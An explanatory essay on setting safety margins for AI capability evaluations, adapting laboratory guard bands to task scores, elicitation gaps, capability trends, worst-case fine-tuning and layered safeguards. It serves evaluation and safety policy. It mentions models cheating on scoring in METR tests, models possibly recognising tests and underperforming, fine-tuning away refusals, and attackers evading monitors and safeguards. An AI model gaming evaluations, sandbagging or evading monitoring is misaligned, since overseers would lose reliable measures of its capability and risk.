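Laboratories that check products against a limit often leave a *guard band*, a gap between the limit and the highest measured value they will accept. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, describes it as basically "a safety factor". Its width is usually a multiple of the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error. When the score is the share of tasks solved,

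```
standard error  =  √( score × (1 − score) / number of tasks )
```

Suppose the capability threshold is 40% and the guard band is two standard errors. A model passes if its score plus two standard errors is at most 40%. If it scores 30% on 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.2 points, the total is 36.5%, and the model passes. If it scores 30% on 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.5 points, the total is 43%, and the model fails. The alert level is therefore about 33% with 200 tasks and 27% with 50.

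ILAC lists several widths, each with the chance of *false acceptance*, which means passing something that is really over the limit. Applied to the 40% threshold, they give these alert levels:

| Guard band | Chance of false acceptance | Alert level, 200 tasks | Alert level, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.66 standard errors | Under 5% | 34% | 29% |
| 2 standard errors | Under 2.5% | 33% | 27% |
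| 3 standard errors | Under 0.16% | 30% | 22% |
| 6 standard errors | Under 1 in a million | 22% | 12% |

The chances apply to a score right at the alert level and are smaller for lower scores. They also depend on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution. This approximation is fair for 200 tasks, rougher for 50, and unreliable for one-in-a-million events.

A wider guard band also produces more false alarms. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the guide ILAC draws on for the mathematics, explains that moving the acceptance limit reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. With a band of two standard errors, a model whose true success rate is 30%, well under the threshold, would still fail about two times in three on 50 tasks, but only about one time in six on 200. Adding tasks therefore reduces false alarms without making the rule less cautious.

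ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before any measurement, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one. The customer chooses the rule and bears the risk of a wrong verdict. An AI developer usually chooses the rule and runs the test itself, but other people bear much of the risk of a false acceptance, so they have more reason than a laboratory's customer to want the rule written down beforehand.

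Laboratories can also report four verdicts instead of two. With a threshold of 40%, 200 tasks and a band of two standard errors on either side, a score below 33% would be a pass, 33% to 40% a conditional pass, 40% to 47% a conditional fail, and above 47% a fail. A conditional pass means that the model scored under the threshold but that chance could account for it.

The guard band depends on the quality of each laboratory's test, so two laboratories can apply the same rule and reach different verdicts on the same item. Some regulators avoid this by fixing the band. The World Anti-Doping Agency bases its band on the largest uncertainty it will accept from any laboratory, and every laboratory adds that same amount to the limit. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on a minimum number of tasks and a single alert level. Their verdicts would be easier to compare, though a developer would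 gain nothing from having a better test.

ILAC also distinguishes the risk of falsely accepting one item from the average risk over many. If most of a customer's instruments are well within the limit, false acceptances are rare on average, but an instrument that measures right at the limit may still have a nearly 50% chance of being over it. Similarly, even if most of a developer's models have been far below the threshold, the average risk is a poor guide to the risk for the newest model, because developers make each model more capable than the last and will eventually test one that is close to the threshold.

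### Proving danger or excluding it

Police officers use a guard band on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of a radar whose standard error is 2% of the measured speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, the police must measure at least 107 km/h. A driver measured at 104 km/h would not get a ticket, even though they were probably speeding.

For an AI model, the equivalent is to act only when the *lower confidence bound*, the lowest true success rate that is reasonably consistent with the score, is above the threshold. The developer then acts once the test has shown danger. The guard band in the earlier example uses the *upper confidence bound*, the highest true rate reasonably consistent with the score, so the developer acts unless the test has excluded danger. With a threshold of 40% and two standard errors, the two rules lead to very different alert levels:

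| Rule | 200 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless danger is excluded (upper bound) | 33% | 27% |
| Act once danger is shown (lower bound) | 47% | 54% |

Under the lower-bound rule, a developer benefits from a poor test. If it cuts its test from 200 tasks to 50, its model can reach 54%, far above the threshold, before the developer has to act. Under the upper-bound rule, the same cut makes the developer act sooner.

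The lower-bound rule suits penalties, where a false accusation does serious harm. A regulator could reasonably fine a developer only when it is confident that a model was over the threshold. For decisions about adding safeguards, a missed danger could kill people, which is worse than the money and time lost to a false alarm. The two rules can also be used together, with the developer adding safeguards when the upper bound crosses the threshold and the regulator imposing penalties only when the lower bound does.

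### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Dangerous tasks are often too long and expensive to run hundreds of times. One example is the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network on which Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber floor. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts. The standard error formula is useless here because it gives zero for a score of zero, even though ten failures don't rule out success on a later attempt.

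An exact calculation asks how high the true success rate could be if ten failures in a row were still plausible. A model that succeeds with probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For any other upper bound p, the number of attempts needed is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of (1 − p), rounded up. The 95/95 standard in nuclear engineering also requires 59 simulated accidents without a failure. If the model succeeds once, the developer needs 93 attempts in total to keep the upper bound at 5%.

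Anterola and colleagues list success rates of "< 0.05" for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which each failed ten times, and for Claude Opus 4.5, which failed 15 times. The attempts alone don't support this, because a model that succeeds one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed only 16 of the 32 steps on average, which may justify a lower estimate. But that estimate would depend on a judgement about how steps relate to completed attacks, and the table should include that judgement.

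The rule that Anterola and colleagues propose has a related problem. A model reaches the floor when the lower confidence bound on its completion rate is above zero. They state the rule this way so that the verdict will not depend on "a single noisy draw". However, they use the exact Clopper–Pearson method, in which the lower bound is zero only when there are no successes. One success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of about 0.25%, and one in a thousand gives a far smaller bound that is still above zero. A single success therefore triggers the rule, just as it would without a confidence bound.

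The number of attempts then matters a great deal. A model that completes the attack 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of reaching the floor in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number in advance, which prevents them from stopping at a convenient moment, but a developer could still choose a small number. An upper-bound rule would remove the advantage of doing so. For instance, the rule could require the developer to act unless it had excluded a success rate of 5%, which would take at least 59 attempts. At 100 million tokens each, these would use up to 5.9 billion tokens. A developer unwilling to pay for them could treat the model as over the floor.

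A lower-bound rule with a higher cut-off would at least do what Anterola and colleagues intended, but with ten attempts, one more completion can change the result. Suppose a developer had to act when the lower bound exceeded 5%. Based on OpenAI's own documentation, Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed two attempts in ten. The interval for that result is roughly 3% to 56%, so OpenAI would not have to act. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a report on AISI's own tests, gives three completions in ten for the same model. The lower bound would then be about 7%, and OpenAI would have to act.

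More attempts at one task also cannot replace more tasks. Fifty-nine failures on one simulated network are weak evidence that a model would fail on another network with different weaknesses. For the same reason, a developer learns less from five attempts at each of 40 tasks than from one attempt at each of 200. When AISI calculates the uncertainty in its cyber time horizons, it resamples both the tasks and the attempts, so the error range includes chance variation from both.

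Sometimes a test sets no useful upper bound on a model's capability. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks has only six that AISI estimates would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI cannot determine how quickly the model's success would decline on longer tasks. These results therefore cannot show that the model is below a 40-hour threshold, and under an upper-bound rule it would fail the test.

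### What the test conditions leave out

A guard band covers only random error. OIML assumes that testers have already corrected every significant systematic error they know of, such as a scale that always reads 2 grams too low. Under-elicitation is a systematic error of this kind. If a developer gives its model too little computing time, running ten times as many tasks will only measure the model's performance under that limit more precisely.

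Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on the attack range by up to 59%, so a developer that tested with 10 million tokens would need to allow for a factor of up to about 1.6 to cover users with 100 million. AISI expects performance on its ranges to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures their time horizons, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. It sets the limit because models without one succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon, and because it wants results to be comparable over time. Those are sound reasons when tracking progress, but the published time horizon is a poor measure of distance from a threshold unless someone adds an allowance for the limit.

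The *harness*, the software that presents tasks to a model and manages its tools and memory, can also change the score. Suppose a model scores 30% with a standard harness that works the same way for every developer's models, and 45% with one that uses its developer's own features for managing the model's context. If the threshold is 40%, the model exceeds it only with the second harness.

The standard harness is better for comparing the model with a rival's. But a developer measuring how far the model is from a threshold should use the higher score if users could obtain the same features, because an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker harness.

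The scoring rules can have an even larger effect. METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning it found a way to get the marks without doing the task as intended. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

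Suppose the threshold is 40 hours and the alert level is 10, as in the earlier example. The model is below the threshold at 11.3 hours and above it at 71. All three figures are above the alert level, so the developer would have to act whichever scoring rule it used. If the alert level were 20 hours, whether the developer had to act would depend on the scoring rule.

Each way of scoring can be defended. Counting a cheating attempt as a success can overstate the model's ability, but counting it as a failure can understate it, because the model may have cheated only because a shortcut was available. In a hacking test, a model that breaks into the scoring software has demonstrated some of the skill the test is supposed to measure. A developer trying to rule out danger should start from the highest of the three figures and explain any reduction. The higher figures are especially uncertain because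 METR's tasks were already close to saturation in May 2026. That uncertainty is another reason for caution under an upper-bound rule.

Developers also differ in how many attempts they allow a model at each task. The Future of Life Institute, which compared eight developers' published practice with the EU Code's requirements on elicitation, found that Anthropic reported results for five attempts in some biological tests. OpenAI reported results for 12 attempts at hacking exercises, and Google DeepMind for between 10 and 50 in cyber tests. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 41% with five attempts, 72% with 12 and 99.5% with 50. Readers who see only the final percentage could mistake a difference in the number of attempts for a difference between models.

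The Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models it examined from the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). These developers may still have used some, but outsiders cannot tell and so cannot work out how large an allowance their results need.

### Estimating the elicitation gap

A developer can estimate part of the gap by repeating the test with one condition changed at a time. The most systematic published attempt is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), led by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more inference compute than most published tests allow. When a model ran out of space for its working text, the software replaced the older part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and in half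 the runs they learned after each submission whether it was correct.

The table shows the average gain from the larger token budget, followed by the average gain from the first submission to the best result. These gains should not be added together, because they overlap when later submissions use some of the extra tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
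|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

No single allowance would suit all five benchmarks. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing, while on Humanity's Last Exam a larger budget added 12 points. The gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. A developer therefore has to measure the gap on the test it uses for its threshold, rather than use a figure from another subject.

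Whether the developer should tell the model when it is right depends on the danger being tested. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so a cyber test with feedback is realistic. Someone following a laboratory protocol may wait days for a result that is hard to interpret, so a biological test with instant feedback would overstate how much the model helps.

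Scoring can also overstate ability. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even in runs where the model received no feedback and a user might not have known which answer to trust. When they counted only the first or last submission, most scores fell. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

To see whether scores have levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

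```
growth  =  (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log10(2)
```

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as weak growth. Suppose the model that scored 30% on 200 tasks had a budget of 10 million tokens and scored 27% with 5 million. Its growth is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. If growth continues at that rate, the model will reach the alert level of 33% at about 22 million tokens and the threshold of 40% at 100 million. The model passed the guard band comfortably, but a determined user could bring it to the threshold just by using more tokens.

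This growth estimate has its own sampling error. Three percentage points on 200 tasks is six tasks, so the true growth could easily be 50% smaller or larger. With only 12 mathematics problems and five attempts at each, one late success is enough to count as continued growth. A developer should estimate the uncertainty in the growth rate as well as in the score, and use the upper end of the range if it wants to rule out danger.

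By this measure, all ten models that took a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the attack range, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one, even though AISI expects recent models to benefit most from larger budgets. In most cases, then, even these unusually large budgets were too small to show where cyber performance levels off.

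A plateau in a model's scores does not prove that the model has reached its limit. The test may have capped the number of steps, or the harness may have handled the model's memory badly. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques that work on any benchmark, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. They also found that splitting the same budget across several separate attempts worked better on question-and-answer tests than on tasks in which the model changes a computer's files as it works. A developer that tries only one setup may see scores level off when another setup would raise them further.

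Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets and solved harder tasks more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones mostly kept improving. An allowance measured on last year's model is therefore probably too small for this year's, even on the same test.

Better tools and fine-tuning need separate trials. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that on some practical tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. McFadyen and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, so the gains they report exclude anything fine-tuning would add. Developers can test a version without refusal training, which better shows what someone could do after removing the refusals from downloaded weights. They can also fine-tune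 the model on tasks that resemble the dangerous one and measure how much the score rises.

How much to allow for under-elicitation depends on the attacker the developer has in mind. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework that commits testers to extrapolating their elicitation effort to the resources "available to actors in threat models". They scored the framework 75% on this criterion, partly because it doesn't state what those resources are. A developer could state them, for example as a budget of $50,000 and three months' work by two programmers. Others could then dispute those figures or recalculate the allowance for an attacker with more resources.

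### Checking against past tests

All of these trials measure what the developer's own staff can get a model to do. To learn what its staff tend to miss, a developer can divide the best result anyone later achieved with each earlier model by that model's original test result. Suppose the ratios for five models are 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6. An allowance equal to their average, about 1.7, would have been too small for two of the models.

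Even the largest ratio offers limited protection. If the next model follows the same pattern as the previous five, its ratio has a one-in-six chance of exceeding all of theirs. The developer would need 19 past models to reduce that chance to one in twenty, and few developers have comparable records for that many. The next model may also depart from the pattern, because newer models gain more from large budgets. The ratios already include gains from tools developed after the original tests, so a developer that uses the ratios should not add another allowance for those gains.

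In one of OIML's examples, a laboratory checks its procedure by adding a known amount of a banned steroid to ten clean samples and measuring them in the usual way. The results show how much the measurements vary and whether they are too high or too low on average. An AI developer could similarly give its testers an older model for which outsiders have published much better results, without telling them the results. If the testers reached only two thirds of the known ability, the developer would have direct evidence for an allowance of at least 1.5.

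*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more pessimistic. It states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks. Read strictly, this would mean that every model fails an upper-bound rule, so the rule could not show which models need safeguards most urgently. A developer can still rule out something narrower, such as a success rate above 5% for an attacker with a stated budget and tools. This claim is weaker than "the model is safe", but outsiders can test it. The developer will have to revise it when attackers can afford more.

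### Models that recognise a test

These methods all assume that the model performs as well as it can under the test conditions. Some models may recognise that they are being tested, and some may underperform, whether or not anyone intended it. The Future of Life Institute notes that the EU Code calls on signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model.

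A numerical allowance works poorly when a model holds back, because the error has no obvious limit. A model with too few tokens usually completes part of the task, which gives some idea of what it would do with more, but a model that holds back could score anything from zero to its full ability. More attempts would only narrow the error range around the wrong score. A larger token budget might not raise the score either, and the scores would then level off just as they do when a model has reached its limit.

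The same behaviour could also lower the results of every test at once, so agreement between tests would be weak evidence that they were right. Honest results from earlier models would also be of little use in predicting how the first model to behave differently would perform. A larger safety factor does not correct for this, just as it does not correct for gross errors in a building's design. A developer that suspects underperformance needs other evidence, such as whether the model does better after fine-tuning on similar tasks or when the test looks more like ordinary use. Without such evidence, it cannot use the score to show that the model is below the threshold.

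## Allowing for change after the test and for safeguards that fail

A test result describes one version of a model on the day its developer tested it. By the next test, the developer may have trained a stronger version, users may have found better tools for the old one, and attackers may have found a way around its safeguards. A margin needs to allow for each of these changes.

### Progress until the next test

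If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the allowance for progress between two tests is

```
factor  =  2^(interval / doubling time)
```

A developer that retests after one doubling time needs a factor of 2, and one that waits for two doubling times needs a factor of 4. The doubling time depends on which years one counts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, contains three estimates for the time horizon of leading models, which lead to very different factors:

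| Period | Doubling time (days) | Factor for 3 months | Factor for 6 months | Factor for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 17 |

With a capability threshold of 40 hours and a six-month interval, the alert level would be 21 hours on the slowest trend and 9.6 hours on the fastest. The factor of 4 in the earlier example would cover 13 months of progress on the slowest trend but less than six months on the fastest, even if it had nothing else to cover. A developer that claims to allow for six months of progress therefore has to state which trend it assumes.

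The choice of test tasks also affects the trend. METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 then fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new set lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The six-month factor rose from 2.1 to 2.6, although no model had changed. The confidence interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a factor between 2.2 and 3.3. Poleg's chart of METR's data up to April 2026 shows a similar doubling time since 2023, about 129 days.

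The longest trend includes the most models, but it averages in years when progress was slower. The most recent trend is closer to current conditions, but it depends on fewer models and may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on METR's release, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by contrast, a METR researcher found forecasts for software engineering much too conservative only a month after making them. The long-run trend had implied that the best time horizon would grow from about five hours to somewhat under 20 by the end of 2026.

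A model can cross the threshold between tests if the developer assumes too slow a trend. Assuming too fast a trend leads the developer to add safeguards earlier than necessary, which usually does less harm, so a cautious developer would use the fastest trend that the evidence supports. It can also test more often, which makes the choice of trend less important because the factors in the table range only from 1.4 to 2.0 over three months, but from 3.6 to 17 over a year. On the fastest of these trends, a developer that lengthens its interval from three months to six, as Anthropic once did, needs a factor about twice as large.

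The interval has to include the time it takes to act on a result. If a developer tests every three months, takes one month to analyse the results and needs two more to build safeguards, it has to allow for six months of progress.

Under the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier their models have reached, and explain their assumptions. Signatories have to assume some rate of growth to make this estimate, so they could report that rate alongside their margin with little extra work.

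### Why sudden jumps defeat the formula

The formula gives average growth, but progress comes in steps, when developers finish new models. METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which came out less than two months later. Even the fastest trend predicts growth by a factor of only about 1.5 in that time. The error ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the true jump may have been smaller. But if models scatter evenly around a trend, about half will exceed an allowance that covers only the trend.

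A developer can widen its margin to allow for this scatter, for instance by using the largest past departure from its trend. That doesn't help if the measured ability has so far been zero. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed all ten of its attempts at the 32-step network attack, but two months later Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues note that an earlier report gave three. A growth rate fitted to earlier completions could not have predicted either figure, because the earlier models had none and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Chance is unlikely to explain the six successes, because if the two models were equally capable, all six would go to the same model only about 1% of the time.

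The average number of completed steps gave more warning. Extending the rise from 11 in November 2025 to 16 in February would have given a forecast of about 20 in April, close to the actual 22. But it would not have shown that a model at that level could complete the whole attack in more than half of its attempts.

Developers can reduce this problem by testing when something changes as well as on fixed dates. The EU Code lets signatories schedule their lighter tests by training compute, stage of development or the tools a model can use. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for the model's safety, it must complete a full assessment before putting the changed version on the market. Testing in response to changes limits how much can change between tests, whereas setting a larger factor relies on an estimate of that change.

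### Gains to a finished model

A finished model can still become more capable when someone gives it better prompts, connects it to tools or fine-tunes it. But it does not improve at the rate of the trend, because the trend describes new models.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such gains on one scale. They asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the new technique, and called the answer the *compute-equivalent gain*:

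```
compute-equivalent gain  =  C' / C
```

The gain from an enhancement is C'/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C' is the compute needed to train an unenhanced model that performs as well as the enhanced one. In one example, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the one most likely to be right. The pair outperformed a model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A single gain above 6 would have exceeded Anthropic's former scaling buffer.

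These numbers are a poor basis for setting allowances for today's models. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose benchmarks on which their methods did well. A gain can also be large because extra training compute barely improves scores on the test used. And a gain equivalent to five times the training compute doesn't mean that a model's time horizon, or its danger, grows fivefold.

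Multiplying the gains would also overstate their combined effect if returns diminish as techniques accumulate. Davidson and colleagues suspected that they do, but had too little data to be sure. One of their examples fits this suspicion. The developers of AlphaCode, a programming system, added six techniques one after another. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but two techniques produced most of the increase, and three others lowered the score slightly.

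Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures at a lower capability than the one considered dangerous. They cited Anthropic's 2023 rule, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the evaluation threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. The margin was part of the scoring rule, so readers could see how cautious the cut-offs were but not how much improvement after the test they would cover.

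PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4*, reports that OpenAI's additional training raised the model's performance on agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then tried better prompts and tools, but the further gains were small and not statistically significant. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* presents this work as a basis for rough predictions of later gains. The results suggest that a competent developer has already made most of the easy improvements by the time it finishes a model, although a small experiment can miss a real effect.

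In a newer comparison, METR's 2026 update reports results from moving its tests from one software system to another. The estimated time horizon differed by a factor of 1.5 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and by less than 1.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. On the revised task set, all three models compared scored about the same on both systems. Nobody was trying to raise the scores, so these figures show how much an incidental change of setup can matter. Deliberate effort to raise scores can have a larger effect, as McFadyen and colleagues found when they gave models larger token budgets.

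### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough published attempt to find out what capabilities an attacker could add to a finished model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

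They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to find errors in laboratory protocols, among other skills. For cyber, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Multiplying the released model's score by an allowance would still have given zero. A developer therefore has to remove the refusals before measuring the capability, then apply the allowance to that result. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

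In cyber, fine-tuning made little difference. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the range of chance, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this mostly to general weaknesses, such as managing time and tools poorly, which extra hacking practice did not fix. No other method they tried, including other training data and choosing the best of several next steps, added more than four percentage points. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

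OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's High threshold in either domain. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned model scored lower than o3 on most of OpenAI's internal tests and about the same on a set of outside biology tests.

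This is good evidence about one model in August 2025, but the cyber result in particular may not hold for later ones. If general weaknesses limited this model, a newer one without them might gain much more from the same training. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a patient attacker might do better. They expect that even small downloadable models could eventually reach High if progress continues.

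### Why downloadable weights need the largest allowance

A developer that hosts its own model needs to allow for the gains outsiders could make before the next test. Suppose better tools and fine-tuning raise a finished model's time horizon by a factor of 1.5 a year. If tests are six months apart, the allowance is a factor of about 1.2. If the next test shows faster growth, the developer can restrict the model.

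Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them if a new test shows more risk, so the allowance has to cover the whole period in which someone might use the model to cause harm. At the same rate of growth, the allowance would be a factor of 3.4 for three years and 7.6 for five. Growth may slow during that period, but the developer has to judge this before release and cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

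*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative example of a *safety case*, a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompting and *scaffolding* (software that organises a model's work), and for additional training with over 10% of the original compute. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This gives the developer of a hosted model a clear date or event for reconsidering its decision, but a developer that had released the weights for download could do nothing about the existing copies.

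The allowance could arguably be smaller, because attackers will probably abandon an old model when a better one becomes available, so it may be dangerous only for a short time. Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to what gpt-oss added to existing technology because they could not intervene after release. They found that another downloadable model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. But they did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated their abilities. They also warned that a series of small steps could eventually bring downloadable models to a dangerous level. Even if a comparison with existing models shows that one more release changes little, it doesn't measure how far that release is from the threshold.

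### How much the safeguards have to stop

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the safety of its release depends on its safeguards. By Anterola and colleagues' harm calculation, safeguards on a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have to cut *exposure*, the added harm relative to a public interface, to about 1.5% to keep harm below $1 billion a year, or to about 0.74% to keep it below $500 million.

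The 1.5% figure comes from dividing $1 billion by the estimated $67.9 billion of harm under public access, so any error in that estimate affects it too. If cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year rather than $500 billion, exposure of about 7% would be low enough. If it costs $1 trillion, exposure would have to be about 0.7%. If AI helped defenders enough to cancel the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, about 5.5% would be low enough. Anterola and colleagues call the percentages targets for auditors and do not claim that any existing safeguards meet them. To check whether safeguards do, auditors would need data on how often false identities pass, how often attackers evade monitoring, and how easily they can take over accounts or get access through someone else.

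A developer can still calculate a margin from a target of this kind. If the most exposure it can accept is 1.5% and its tests indicate 0.5%, the safeguards have a safety factor of 3. But a filter that lets through 1.5% of dangerous requests does not necessarily limit exposure to 1.5%, because an attacker who can make 46 independent attempts has an even chance of getting at least one past it. The developer should therefore measure how many attackers succeed within a realistic number of attempts, and how much they can then do.

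To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of attackers get past the safeguards, testers would have to simulate at least 199 attackers without one success. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers like the ones they simulated. Real attackers share successful methods, so one new jailbreak could quickly raise the failure rate across all attackers.

### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

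Developers often use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a model's refusals and a separate monitoring system each fail against one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail against 1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a disguised request that neither recognises. These account for 1% of all attacks. Each safeguard also fails separately in another 9%, so:

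```
both fail  =  shared cause  +  separate causes
           =  0.1 × 0.1     +  0.09 × 0.09
           =  1%            +  0.8%            =  1.8%
```

If the limit were 1.5%, the two safeguards would pass under the assumption of independence and fail with this small overlap. A third safeguard of the same quality would help less than expected:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards |
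|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Adding layers cannot bring the combined failure rate below the rate of the shared failures. A developer that wants to lower the rate below 1.1% would do better to look for the common cause than to add a fourth layer of the same kind.

A common cause could defeat several AI safeguards at once. If a developer builds its monitor from the model being monitored, both may misclassify the same request. A criminal who takes over a vetted customer's account passes the identity check, and the monitor may then treat unusual requests as legitimate. Someone who steals the weights bypasses refusals, monitoring and account bans.

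Differences in attackers' skill have the same effect, even when the safeguards share no technical flaw. If one attacker in ten can defeat each of two safeguards 91% of the time, and the other nine succeed only 1% of the time, each safeguard fails against 10% of attacks on average. But both fail together in about 8.3% of attacks, because the same skilled people defeat both. Anterola and colleagues leave out this kind of correlation between the stages of an attack in their calculation for cyberattacks. For biological attacks, they account for it by setting the chance of success at each stage according to the type of attacker.

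Developers can measure the overlap by testing safeguards together. When testers get past the first safeguard, they should continue the same attack and record how often it also defeats the second. In the example with a tenth of failures in common, this would happen 18% of the time rather than 10%. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference.

### Buffers during deployment

A developer can also limit the damage from a wrong estimate by releasing a model slowly and keeping the ability to stop. Davidson and colleagues suggested that a developer may need a smaller safety buffer if it monitors how people use and enhance its model and can intervene. The EU Code lists staged access as one possible safeguard. A developer can start by withholding the weights and limiting access to vetted users, then admit more people as monitoring results come in.

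An uneventful first stage can be weak evidence of safety. If one user in 10,000 would find a dangerous use, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. The chance may be lower if vetting keeps out the people most likely to look for dangerous uses. Staged access is more useful for limiting how many people can exploit a failure than for proving that there is none.

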